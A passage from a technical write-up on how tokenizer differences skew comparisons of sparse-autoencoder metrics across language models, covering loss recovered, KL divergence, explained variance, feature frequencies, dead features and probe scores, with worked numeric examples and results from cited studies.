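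If ablation replaces a transformer's residual stream after some layer with one fixed vector at every position, the model predicts the next token with the same probabilities at every position, whatever the text. In each later layer, attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the current and earlier positions. These vectors are now all equal and the weights add up to one, so the average is the same everywhere. The rest of the layer handles each position separately, so equal inputs give equal outputs.

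Let q(v) be the constant probability that the ablated model gives to token v, and let f(v) be the share of the text's tokens that are v. Averaging the loss over the text gives

ablated loss = −Σ f(v) log q(v) = −Σ f(v) log f(v) + Σ f(v) log [f(v) / q(v)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the token frequencies. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from f to q, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best constant prediction is therefore f, the unigram distribution, and no ablated model of this kind can have a loss below the unigram entropy.

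That entropy depends on the tokenizer because it is calculated from token frequencies. The previous section assumed unigram losses of 10 bits per token for tokenizer A and 11 for tokenizer B, which are 6.93 and 7.62 nats. The ablated losses of 7.40 and 7.68 are a little above these minimums. If both ablated models predicted the exact token frequencies, loss recovered would be 0.912 for model A and 0.899 for model B. In this example, about two-thirds of the gap in loss recovered comes from the unigram entropies. The rest comes from how closely each ablated model's constant prediction matches the token frequencies.

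The unigram model has a lower loss per byte with tokenizer B (2.29 bits against 2.50) because longer tokens already capture some of the patterns in the text. The full model therefore improves on this baseline by less, so the same increase in loss from the sparse autoencoder is a larger share of the improvement. With an exact unigram baseline, the denominator is the negative of the unigram-normalized loss from the previous section, which is also not comparable across tokenizers.

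### The choice of ablation

To compute the ablated loss, Karvonen and colleagues replace activations with zeros, while *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with the mean activation over a dataset. Each replacement makes the model's prediction constant, but the two predictions can differ greatly.

In some model families, including Llama, the layers have no bias terms, which are fixed numbers that many networks add to their results. A zero vector therefore passes through every later layer unchanged, and the model gives all tokens the same probability. Its ablated loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, as it was for the untrained model in the previous section. If models A and B are built this way, zero ablation gives them losses of 10.40 and 11.78 nats per token, and loss recovered becomes 0.950 for model A and 0.946 for model B. Both scores have risen and the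 gap between them has shrunk from 0.020 to 0.004, although the autoencoders are the same.

Models with bias terms can do worse than this after zero ablation, because their later layers never received a zero vector in training. In the first section's example, the ablated loss of 13.0 nats is higher than the loss from uniform guessing with either vocabulary. Replacing activations with their mean usually gives a lower ablated loss, because the mean is closer to what the later layers normally receive. But it doesn't necessarily give the unigram distribution, because the later layers are not linear, and their output for an average input is not the average of their outputs.

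The derivation assumes that researchers replace the activations at every position. Many models put a special token at the start of each text, and if researchers leave its activation unchanged, later positions can still attend to it. Predictions can then vary with position but still not with the words, because the special token is the same for every text. Linear attention has a similar effect because it keeps a running state instead of taking a weighted average, and that state can change from one position to the next even when every input is the same. Qwen3.5-2B, one of the models that Ognev and colleagues study, uses linear attention in three of every four blocks. The derivation fails completely for any design that feeds information about individual tokens back into the later layers.

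It also fails when the autoencoder covers only one component. A transformer layer has an attention part and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately, and researchers often train autoencoders on the output of just one of them. Removing that output takes away only one update to the residual stream, which still carries information about the text, so the model can still predict from context. Suppose that removing one MLP's output raises model A's loss from 2.40 to 2.60, and inserting a reconstruction of it raises the loss to 2.44. Loss recovered is then 0.80. A residual-stream autoencoder with the same patched loss would score 0.992, because removing the residual stream raises the loss to 7.40.

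The loss after ablating a single component has no simple relation to token frequencies. It depends on how much the model relies on that component, which the tokenizer might influence. For example, a model that receives "Berlin" as one token relies less on an early layer that helps combine "Ber" and "lin". If researchers publish the clean, patched and ablated losses together with bytes per token, readers can avoid these problems by calculating the extra bits per byte.

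### KL divergence between predictions

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. A patched model could raise that probability in some places and lower it in others, ending up with nearly the same loss but quite different predictions. Researchers therefore also compare the full predictions at each position. If p is the clean model's distribution over the next token and p̃ is the patched model's, then

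KL divergence = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / p̃(v)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The reported score is the average over token positions.

The sum of these divergences has a meaning independent of the tokenizer in one case. If the clean model itself generated the text, then by the chain rule for KL divergence, the expected sum over positions equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole token sequences. If each text also has only one segmentation with any real probability, this equals the divergence between their distributions over texts. Dividing by the number of bytes would then give a fair score.

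Researchers normally use text that people wrote, and for such text the summed KL divergence does depend on how the tokenizer splits it. Suppose the next word must be one of three years. The clean model gives 1945, 1989 and 2010 probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the patched model gives them 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. If the tokenizer keeps each year whole, the KL divergence is 0.104 bits, whichever year appears in the text.

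If a tokenizer splits each year into "19" or "20" and two further digits, the model predicts the year in two steps. The clean and patched models make the same first prediction, with a probability of 1/2 for "19". After "19", the clean model gives "45" and "89" a probability of 1/2 each, while the patched model gives them 3/4 and 1/4. The divergence is 0.208 bits after "19" and zero after "20". On a text with the year 1989, the total is therefore 0.208 bits with split years and 0.104 with whole ones, although each model gives the years the same probabilities under both tokenizers.

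If half the years in the text begin with "19", as the clean model expects, split years also average 0.104 bits. In a collection of history books where nine in ten years begin with "19", split years average 0.187 bits, while whole years still average 0.104. Dividing by bytes does not remove this difference. The rise in loss does not have this problem. For the year 1989, it is 1 bit with either tokenizer.

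The better a model predicts a collection of text, the closer that collection is to what the model could have generated. The discrepancy may therefore be small for a good model and ordinary prose, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

### Converting to byte-level predictions

Researchers can remove the dependence on splits by first converting both predictions to predictions of the next byte. In the example, the clean and patched models then differ at the third digit of 1989, where the divergence is 0.208 bits with either tokenizer. The total divergence depends only on the text and on the probabilities that the clean and patched models give to strings of bytes, so two models with different tokenizers get the same score if they make the same predictions before and after patching. The total is still not the divergence between two distributions over texts, because the text comes from people.

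Simply splitting the text at a chosen byte and predicting the next token does not give an accurate conversion. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Hello wor". After the token " wor", the model OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because its tokenizer never splits "world" that way. Given only "Hello", it gives " world" a probability of 0.03. The paper reports a loss of 6.94 bits per character when this method is used to predict the next character at random points in English text, compared with 0.85 for the model's ordinary token predictions.

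The correct method adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that could produce the string so far. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) calls this set of sequences a covering. Each sequence decodes to text that begins with the string, and only its last token may run past the string's end. For GPT-2 and "Hello, worl", the covering has 36,608 sequences, but the one ending in " world" has about 98 percent of the probability. The probability that "d" comes next is the total for "Hello, world" divided by the total for "Hello, worl". *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) derives a similar result for any tokenizer that always splits a given text the same way.

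A covering can grow exponentially with the length of the string, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable groups of sequences at each step. They tested this on four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set. The error relative to a version that kept 128 groups levelled off once they kept about eight.

The usual calculation also overestimated bits per byte for all four models, because it leaves out the probability they assigned to segmentations that the tokenizer does not produce. This qualifies the earlier finding that almost all of a text's probability is on the tokenizer's own segmentation, although 4,000 bytes is a small sample.

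Hayase and colleagues count only sequences that the tokenizer could produce. For tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, everything except the last few bytes then has a single possible split. On strings of 100 characters, their method ran the model on 24.24 tokens on average, compared with 23.51 for ordinary reading and about 2 × 10³⁰ for the full covering. The converted OLMo2-1B scored 0.87 bits per character on English. The converted Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.43 on Chinese, compared with 3.50 when the original model predicted tokens. A difference this small may not come from the conversion, because the token predictions start at token boundaries and the character predictions can start anywhere.

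Researchers developed these methods for other uses, such as continuing a prompt that stops mid-word, but could apply them to an autoencoder. They would convert the clean and patched models to predict bytes, calculate the KL divergence between their next-byte predictions and average it over the bytes of the text. Vieira and colleagues average a related distance in this way to measure the error of their approximation. This takes several times as much computation as an ordinary run because it requires a prediction for every byte instead of every token.

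The autoencoder also has to reconstruct activations for token sequences that branch off from the actual text. If the calculation includes segmentations that the tokenizer never produces, some of these activations are unlike anything in the autoencoder's training data. The score then partly measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar activations.

Another conversion needs less computation because it uses only the model's predictions along the text's own tokens. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), a study of training byte-level models to imitate token-level ones, describes this conversion. To predict the first byte of a token, it takes each possible byte and adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with it, which gives the exact answer. For later bytes, it keeps only the tokens that match the bytes so far. In the paper's example, the model gives the token "is" a probability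 of 0.125. When the conversion predicts the byte after "is", it drops that token and keeps only longer ones such as "isu" and "isk". An exact answer would require running the model again with "is" as a complete token.

With this shortcut, the prediction is exact for one byte in every token, which is 25 percent of the bytes for tokenizer A and 21 percent for tokenizer B. The size of the error can therefore depend on the tokenizer, so the shortcut is less suitable for comparing autoencoders than for training.

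### Explained variance

Explained variance does not involve predictions. The number of tokens cancels in its ratio of summed squared distances, but both sums are taken over token positions, which depend on the tokenizer. For example, Model A has an activation at " Ber", before it processes the rest of the word, while Model B has none at that point.

Suppose the autoencoders for models A and B both leave 15 percent of the variance unexplained at tokens that end a word and 30 percent at tokens that stop partway through one, and that activations vary equally at both kinds of token. If 20 percent of model A's tokens stop partway through a word and 6 percent of model B's do, explained variance is 0.820 for model A and 0.841 for model B. The autoencoders are equally good on each kind of token, so the difference comes entirely from the share of tokens that stop partway through a word.

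Weighting each token by its bytes reduces the influence of short fragments. If tokens that end partway through a word average 2.8 bytes in both models, the scores become 0.829 and 0.845, and the gap shrinks from 0.021 to 0.016. Byte weighting gives the word "Berlin" the same total weight in both models, but model A still splits that weight between two activations, one of which has no counterpart in model B.

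Papers also differ in how they calculate the score. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length before measuring errors. Ognev and colleagues add up the errors of the original activations, so longer activations count for more. In some models, a few positions have activations many times longer than the rest, and these can dominate the sum. Ognev and colleagues checked for positions with activations more than eight times the typical length and found none at the layers they used. The typical length varies by a factor of about a thousand across their four models, but multiplying all of a model's activations by a constant does not change the ratio.

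### Four real autoencoders

*SharedSAE* mainly aims to train one dictionary of features that several models can share. For comparison, Ognev and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each of four models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The models come from different developers and use different tokenizers. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, with 128 active at a time, and reads the residual stream about 85 percent of the way through the model. The training text was English web pages chosen for educational value. The table gives the results for these separate autoencoders.

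| | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss, nats per token | 2.379 | 2.427 | 2.736 | 2.519 |
| Explained variance | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 |
| Loss recovered | 0.974 | 0.937 | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.186 | 0.399 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| Tokens per chunk of text | 374 | 364 | 369 | 367 |

The KL divergence for Llama is 2.15 times that for Qwen3. The last row gives the average number of tokens each tokenizer produces from the same chunks of text, excluding special and whitespace-only tokens. Llama's tokenizer produces 2.7 percent fewer than Qwen3's. Multiplying each divergence by the number of tokens gives the total per chunk. The ratio of these totals is 2.09, so token counts explain almost none of the gap.

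Tokenizers can produce similar token counts even when they split the text differently. Qwen3 and Gemma make every digit a separate token, so "1989" takes four tokens in each. But the tokenizers split most of this text the same way. When Ognev and colleagues matched the four token sequences, 93 percent of the matched stretches were a single token in every model. Segmentation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of a twofold difference, though the tokenizers could still have affected how the models developed during training.

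The autoencoders' training length does not explain the gap between Llama and Qwen3 either. After eight passes through the data, the divergences were 0.484 for Llama and 0.243 for Qwen3, a ratio of 2.0. Longer training did reverse the order of Gemma and OLMo. Gemma's divergence fell from 0.423 after eight passes to 0.246 at the end, while OLMo's fell only from 0.309 to 0.262. The layer may matter as well. In an earlier experiment at about half depth, with less data and 256 active features, explained variance was 0.712 for OLMo and 0.782 for Llama, whereas in the main experiment the two are almost equal.

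The loss recovered is nearly the same for both models, with 2.6 percent of the ablation range lost in Qwen3 and 2.9 percent in OLMo, but the KL divergence is 41 percent higher in OLMo. One possible reason is that ablation raises the loss more in OLMo. If the KL divergence roughly equalled the rise in loss caused by the autoencoder, ablation would have to raise the loss by about 7.2 nats per token in Qwen3 and 9.0 in OLMo. These estimates are rough because the KL divergence equals the autoencoder's rise in loss on average only for text that the clean model generated.

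Within a single model, where the ablated loss is fixed, the measures change together more closely. Replacing Qwen3's own autoencoder with the shared one raises the unrecovered share of the loss from 2.6 to 4.2 percent, an increase of about 60 percent, and raises the KL divergence by 66 percent. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between squared error and KL divergence when they varied only the size of the autoencoder. Such a relationship may not hold between models. Llama and OLMo have almost the same explained variance, but Llama's KL divergence is about 50 percent higher than OLMo's.

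A small difference in token counts can change which of two models has the lower loss when their losses are close. Qwen3 has a lower clean loss per token than Llama, but multiplying by the tokens per chunk gives about 890 nats per chunk for Qwen3 and 883 for Llama. A gap this small could easily be chance, since Ognev and colleagues measured the losses on only 160 sequences and counted the tokens on different text.

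Each of those sequences is 256 tokens long, so the models receive different amounts of text. At the rates in the table, Llama's 256 tokens cover 2.7 percent more text than Qwen3's. The difference would be much larger for tokenizers A and B, since 256 tokens cover 1,024 bytes with A and about 1,229 with B. Model B would then have a longer context, and its losses would include about 200 bytes of each passage that model A never processes. To avoid this, researchers can choose passages by length in bytes and give every model the same ones.

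## Comparing how often and how many features activate

Dividing a feature's activation count by bytes instead of tokens removes the tokenizer's effect for some features and makes it larger for others, depending on what the feature responds to. The three cases below follow from the definitions and use invented numbers. The text is the same million bytes as before, with 250,000 tokens for model A and 208,333 for model B.

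### Events, passages and split words

Suppose the text contains 500 dates, each a year such as 1989, and each model's autoencoder has a feature that activates once per date, on the last token of the year. The feature activates on 0.200 percent of tokens in model A and 0.240 percent in model B. The frequency is 20 percent higher in model B only because its tokenizer splits the same text into fewer tokens. In both models, the feature activates 0.5 times per 1,000 bytes. Dividing by bytes works here because each date produces one activation in both models.

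Other features stay active through a whole passage. Suppose 100,000 bytes of the text are French, which tokenizer A cuts into 40,000 tokens and tokenizer B into 25,000. A feature that is active on every French token has a frequency of 16 percent for model A and 12 percent for model B. Dividing the number of activations by bytes instead gives 0.040 and 0.025 activations per byte, so model A's figure is 60 percent higher than model B's, up from 33 percent. Only the amount of text the feature covers is the same for both models, so the measure to compare is the byte-weighted share. This is the number of bytes in tokens where the feature is active, divided by all the bytes in the text, and it is 10 percent for both models.

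In the third case, a feature is active on every token of a word, like the earlier feature that is active on every token of a year. Suppose the word is "Berlin" and it occurs 300 times. Only tokenizer A splits it into two tokens, so the feature activates 600 times in model A and 300 times in model B. Counting the words in which the feature is active gives 300 for both models, and so the same rate per byte. The byte-weighted share is also the same, because the word and the space before it take up seven bytes in both.

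| | Dates, A | Dates, B | French, A | French, B | "Berlin", A | "Berlin", B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 0.200% | 0.240% | 16% | 12% | 0.240% | 0.144% |
| Activations per 1,000 bytes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 25 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Byte-weighted share | 0.10% | 0.25% | 10% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.21% |

None of these measures works for all three features. The byte-weighted share fails for dates because the last token of "1989" covers two bytes for model A and five for model B. The share of tokens fails for all three, since it is higher for model B on dates and for model A on the other two.

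The same problem can arise within a single model when it processes different kinds of text. Tokenizer A averages 2.5 bytes per token on the French part and about 4.3 on the rest. If dates are equally common per byte in both parts, the date feature activates on 0.125 percent of French tokens and 0.214 percent of the others. Someone looking for features that respond less to French could pick this one by mistake.

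### Telling the cases apart

The pattern of a feature's activations within and across words shows which case applies, but its overall frequency does not. The following procedure requires a record of which features are active at each token and which bytes each token covers.

1. Divide the text into words in the same way for both models, for instance at spaces and punctuation.
2. Count a word as active if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens.
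3. For each active word with two or more tokens, calculate (active tokens − 1) / (tokens − 1), and average the results. This number, the fill, is 0 for a feature that activates once per word and 1 for a feature that is active on every piece.
4. Calculate the share of active words that come just before another active word. This is the carry-over. Compare it with the share of all words that are active, which is what chance would give.

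| Fill | Carry-over | What the feature tracks | Measure to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Near chance | An event | Activations per 1,000 bytes |
| Near 1 | Near chance | A word, including every piece of it | Active words per 1,000 bytes, or the byte-weighted share |
| Near 1 | High | A passage | Byte-weighted share |
| Near 0 | High | Something that happens once per word in a passage | Activations per 1,000 bytes |

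In model A, the date feature has a fill of 0 and the "Berlin" feature has a fill of 1. In model B both words are single tokens, so researchers would have to estimate fill from model A or from other words that tokenizer B splits. If a feature's fill is clearly different in the two models, the two features probably do not track the same thing. Many features will have a fill between 0 and 1, and for those it is safer to report both activations per byte and the byte-weighted share. Chinese has no spaces, and SuperBPE's tokens can cover several words, so both need a different unit in the first step.

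Some features respond to how the tokenizer splits the text. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe features of their shared dictionary, separately for each of the four models. For one feature, all four descriptions were "word-initial uppercase fragment". A tokenizer that splits fewer names produces fewer such fragments, so a model that uses one should activate this feature less often, and a correction should not remove that difference. Another feature behaves like an event. It activates about 50 times per 100,000 positions, and its 15 strongest activations are at the same places in the text in all four models, always on the word "free".

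*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies a property close to carry-over. It measures how far the residual stream points in a feature's direction when the feature activates, and again some number of tokens later. The score is 1 if the whole increase remains and 0 if none of it does. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the score falls more slowly in ordinary documents than in documents pieced together from unrelated sentences, and the speed varies widely between features. Part of a feature's signal can therefore outlast its activation, so a standard autoencoder may record a brief event even though the model carries the information much further.

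They then train an autoencoder in which each feature has a memory. At each token, the feature's state is

new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × current activation

Each feature has its own λ, a number between 0 and 0.999 learned in training. Most features have a short memory and a few have a long one. A probe that uses only the features with the longest memory identifies the current subject of the text nearly as well as one that uses features chosen with subject labels.

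λ applies once per token, so it must be converted before it can be compared across tokenizers. With λ = 0.9, the state halves in about 6.6 tokens, which is 26 bytes for model A and 32 for model B. The state in model B would halve over 26 bytes if λ were 0.881. Raising λ to the power 1 / (bytes per token) gives the persistence per byte, which is 0.974 for both model A at λ = 0.9 and model B at λ = 0.881.

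### How many features are active at once

The choice between counting per token and per byte also matters for L0, the total number of features active per token. With an L0 of 128, as in Ognev and colleagues' autoencoders, model A has 250 × 128 = 32,000 activations per 1,000 bytes and model B has 208.3 × 128 = 26,667.

Neither figure measures how complex the models' activations are. The designer set L0 to 128, and the per-byte figures differ only because tokenizer A produces 20 percent more tokens. With 128 of 32,768 features active on each token, the average feature must activate on 0.39 percent of tokens in any model. Under a fixed L0, if one feature becomes more frequent, others must become less frequent.

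L0 can be informative if training determines it, as in a JumpReLU autoencoder, but it is still hard to compare across tokenizers because longer tokens carry more content, while some features describe the passage rather than the token. Suppose each token in both models activates 40 features for properties of the passage, such as its language and topic, plus 22 for each byte the token covers. L0 is then 40 + 22 × 4.0 = 128 for model A and 40 + 22 × 4.8 = 145.6 for model B. The totals per 1,000 bytes are 32,000 and about 30,300. Model B looks more complex per token and model A looks more complex per byte, although both follow the same rule. Comparing per byte would be right only if there were no passage features, and comparing per token only if token length made no difference.

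One way around this is to count how many different features are active at least once in a fixed stretch of text. A stretch of 24 bytes has six tokens for model A and five for model B. If every byte adds new features, the count in this example is 40 + 22 × 24 = 568 for both models. The count still depends on the dictionary, because an autoencoder can divide one concept among several features. Ognev and colleagues, for example, found two features for the word "United". The tokenizer also still affects the maximum count if L0 is fixed at 128, since model A can have up to 768 active features in its six tokens and model B up to 640 in its five.

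Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, avoid the difference in token counts by defining a single L0 for both models. A crosscoder is an autoencoder with one dictionary for the activations of two models. They train theirs on 100 million pairs of activations, comparing model pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Each pair of activations comes from matching stretches of text, which may contain different numbers of tokens. The crosscoder keeps an average of 200 features active per pair of activations, so both models have the same number of feature activations for the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose this average, so it does not show that the two models need equally many features.

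The tokenizer also affects which features an autoencoder learns. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which argues that autoencoders trained on single tokens favour surface-level features, describes a standard training loss that gives every token position equal weight. On the invented text, French would therefore make up 16 percent of the training data for model A's autoencoder and 12 percent for model B's, so model A's autoencoder could reduce its loss more by using part of its dictionary for French. Weighting each token in proportion to its bytes during training would undo this effect, but correcting the frequencies afterwards does not.

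### Dead features

Researchers often classify features by token counts. Gao and colleagues, for example, count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. That is 40 million bytes of text for model A and 48 million for model B, so a rare feature has more chances to activate in model B before it counts as dead.

Suppose a feature responds to an event that occurs at random, on average once every 20 million bytes. A window of 10 million tokens covers 40 million bytes for model A and 48 million for model B, so the probability that the feature never activates in the window is e⁻², or 13.5 percent, for A and e⁻²·⁴, or 9.1 percent, for B. Model A's autoencoder would appear to have about 50 percent more dead features of this kind. Setting the window at 40 million bytes for both models, which is 10 million tokens for A and 8.3 million for B, removes the difference.

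Labeling a feature dead can also change the autoencoder. Gao and colleagues add a term to the training loss that uses the dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss, so a feature is trained differently once it counts as dead. With this term and a particular way of setting the starting weights, 7 percent of features died in the largest autoencoder, compared with up to 90 percent without such measures. Differences in training can therefore affect the number of dead features far more than a 20 percent difference in the window.

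Studies also use windows of different lengths to decide which features are dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens depending on the experiment. It also reports the share of features that are silent within a single batch of text, but calls this measure noisy because rare features often look dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial activations, found that its dead features still activate occasionally, but too rarely for the window to detect. A count of dead features is therefore a count of features that activate below some frequency, and comparing two models requires measuring that frequency in a unit they share.

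### Features that only one model uses

Ognev and colleagues use their shared dictionary to determine which of the four models use each feature. At every position, they select 128 features separately for each model. They count a model as using a feature if they select it for that model at 0.1 percent of positions or more. A feature that only one model uses is "specific" to that model.

With ordinary token counts, a difference in tokenizers alone could make a feature count as specific to one model. If the invented text had 225 dates instead of 500, the date feature would have a frequency of 0.090 percent for model A and 0.108 percent for model B. Only the frequency for model B exceeds the threshold of 0.1 percent, so the feature would count as specific to model B, although it activates on the same dates in both. Ognev and colleagues avoid this by counting only positions that correspond across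 all four models, so every model has the same number of positions.

Their classes still depend heavily on how much text they examine. They found 1,397 specific features on 20,000 positions. When they extended the window to 100,000 positions, only 305 of these (22 percent) were still specific. Another 497 were shared with other models, and 593 fell below the threshold everywhere. The larger window had 1,144 specific features, so more than 800 had previously been in another class. Features that all four models use were much more stable, with 92 percent keeping their class.

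Chance explains part of this. A feature with a true frequency of exactly 0.1 percent will activate about 20 times in 20,000 positions, give or take four or five. If some of the four models' counts fall above 20 and others below, the feature can look specific to some models even when its true frequency is the same in all of them. In 100,000 positions the expected count is 100, give or take 10, so the relative error is less than half as large. Activations also cluster by topic, which makes the real error larger than these estimates. At the average number of positions per chunk of text in Ognev and colleagues' data, 20,000 positions come from fewer than 60 chunks, and a single article on an unusual subject could push a feature over the threshold.

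Keeping only the 128 strongest features creates further false differences between models. A model can respond to a feature that is left out because 128 others are stronger. Ognev and colleagues took the 66 specific features that showed the least agreement between models and measured every model's response without the limit of 128. Of these, 41 were shared, one got a weak response from another model, and 24 (0.07 percent of the dictionary) responded in only one model.

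Anyone using such classes to compare two models should therefore set the threshold per byte or per matched position, and repeat the classification on a second sample of text. They should also leave a feature out of both classes if it is near the threshold in either model.

### Features tied to particular tokens

Some features respond to a single token. If autoencoders tend to learn one feature per common token, the number of such features should depend on the vocabulary. An autoencoder with 32,768 features could have one for every token in tokenizer A's vocabulary, but for at most a quarter of the tokens in tokenizer B's. The features would also differ. Model B's autoencoder could have a feature for the token " Berlin", while model A's would need one that responds to "lin" only after " Ber".

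Studies from 2026 report that anywhere from a fraction of a percent to 90 percent of features are tied to tokens. Much of this variation comes from how the studies define such features.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, use a strict definition. They take the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly and require three things:

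- **Gap.** The strongest activation exceeds the second strongest by at least 30 percent of its own value.
- **Purity.** At least 60 percent of the 20 tokens are the same word, ignoring capitals and a space at the start.
- **Complete word.** The token begins with a space, which excludes fragments from the middle of a word.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 of the 294,912 features across all 12 layers pass, or 0.12 percent. Cho and colleagues report 1.48 percent because they divided the 364 by the number of features in one layer.

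The thresholds affect the reported share even more than the denominator does. In GPT-2 Small, the share is 29.2 percent with a gap of 20 percent, a purity of 50 percent and no requirement for a complete word. The main thresholds reduce it to 17.2 percent, and adding the complete-word requirement reduces it to 1.48 percent. Stricter thresholds on gap and purity reduce it to 0.60 percent. The complete-word requirement causes the largest drop and is also the condition most sensitive to the tokenizer. A feature for " Berlin" in model B can meet it, but the corresponding feature in model A cannot because it activates on "lin".

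In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test how inserting tokens into text changes feature activations. For each setting, they pick the 100 features whose activations differ most between worked reasoning and ordinary web text. They then add to ordinary text a few of the tokens that activate each feature most, such as "wait", sometimes with the words that usually come before them. They call a feature token-driven if this raises its average activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations, and partially or weakly token-driven if the increase is smaller but at least 0.2. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features fall into one of these three groups. In the 14 settings on the main models, only 23 to 66 percent are in the strongest group.

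These percentages cover only part of a dictionary. In the Gemma 3 autoencoders, the 100 features are 0.6 percent of the 16,384 in a dictionary, and Ma and colleagues suspected that their selection method favoured features tied to certain words. They also tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the largest effect for each feature, which raises the share of features that pass. A feature can pass this test while responding to many different tokens, so it may not be a single-token feature in Cho and colleagues' sense.

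Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate from the weights, without using any text, which output tokens a feature makes more likely. They then check whether the top ten are spelled alike, whether the model represents them similarly, and whether the effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged across layers, 24.0 percent of features pass all three tests in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6 percent in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from near zero in the first layers to more than 50 percent in the last. A parallel test of which input tokens a feature recognises shows the reverse pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where many features pass in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the model.

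The cutoffs largely determine how large these shares are. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each test by construction. If the three tests were unrelated, 12.5 percent of features would pass all of them, and if they always agreed, 50 percent would. An average near 25 percent therefore reflects how strongly the tests overlap more than how many features are tied to tokens. The pattern across layers is better evidence because it stays nearly the same when the cutoffs change.

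| Study | A feature counts if | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | One complete word dominates its strongest activations | The features in one layer | 1.48% in GPT-2 Small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B, 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B |
| Liu and Deng | Its weights favour a group of related output tokens | All features in each layer, then averaged | 24–26% in Gemma-2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Inserting a few tokens raises its activation | 100 features chosen for responding to reasoning | 45–90% |

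None of these studies changes the vocabulary while keeping the model the same, so they cannot show whether the number of token-tied features depends on the vocabulary. Cho and colleagues' figures do show that other things matter, because the share is more than two-thirds lower in Gemma-2-9B than in Gemma-2-2B, which has the same tokenizer. Almost no features in Llama-3.1-8B meet the same definition, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the way its autoencoders were converted from TopK to JumpReLU. They find 2,872 when they compare feature weights with token vectors instead, but that method considers at most the top 1 percent of features in each layer, so it cannot measure how common token-tied features are either.

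Ognev and colleagues classify between 1.3 and 1.7 percent of features as single-token detectors in each of their four models, even though the models use different tokenizers. This is only weak evidence that vocabulary has little effect, because the models share one dictionary and training pushed them to use the same features for the same text.

Even a carefully controlled experiment would need a definition that treats both tokenizers alike. Liu and Deng's spelling test is easier to pass with a large vocabulary. The top ten tokens for one of their Gemma-2-9B features include "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". If a smaller vocabulary has only one or two tokens containing "trust", the rest of the same feature's top ten will be spelled differently. Defining the features by words instead of tokens would help. Researchers could count how many of a feature's 20 strongest activations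 lie within the same word, whichever piece of it the feature responds to. The features for "Berlin" in models A and B would then both qualify.

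## Comparing probe scores

The tokenizer affects probe scores mainly through choices that researchers make before calculating any score, so dividing by bytes does little to make the scores comparable. Researchers decide which unit of text to label, which activations the probe reads and how to combine results from several tokens. If they make these choices the same way for both models and count words or documents instead of tokens, most probe scores need no conversion.

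### What carries the label

A label can belong to a word or to a whole document, but models only have activations at tokens. One way to handle a word's label is to copy it onto each of the word's tokens, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) does for BERT, a language model from 2018.

Copying each word's label to its tokens gives two models different tests, even on the same text. Suppose a text has 1,000 labelled words, including 100 city names. Tokenizer A splits every city name into two tokens, tokenizer B splits only 20 of them, and neither splits any other word. Each model's probe is right on 98 percent of the other words and 80 percent of the tokens in city names.

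| | One label per word, both models | Copied labels, A | Copied labels, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,020 |
| Share of labels that are "city" | 10.0% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Accuracy of always answering "not a city" | 90.0% | 81.8% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 96.2% | 94.7% | 95.9% |

The two probes do equally well on each kind of word, but model A's probe scores lower overall because city names make up more of its test. The baseline of always giving the most common answer also differs between the tests, so comparing how much each probe improves on it would be misleading too.

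In real text, the words that get extra weight because they are split tend to be difficult. Byte-pair encoding keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to identify a word's base form and its grammatical form, and found that rare words and rare forms accounted for most of the errors. If a tokenizer splits more words, the probe's score therefore counts more of these errors more than once.

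Researchers can make each word count equally by weighting each token by one over the number of tokens in its word. But the probe still has to decide whether "Ber" is a city, which is a different task from deciding whether "Berlin" is one. Giving each word one label and one input to the probe is simpler.

### Which piece of a word to read

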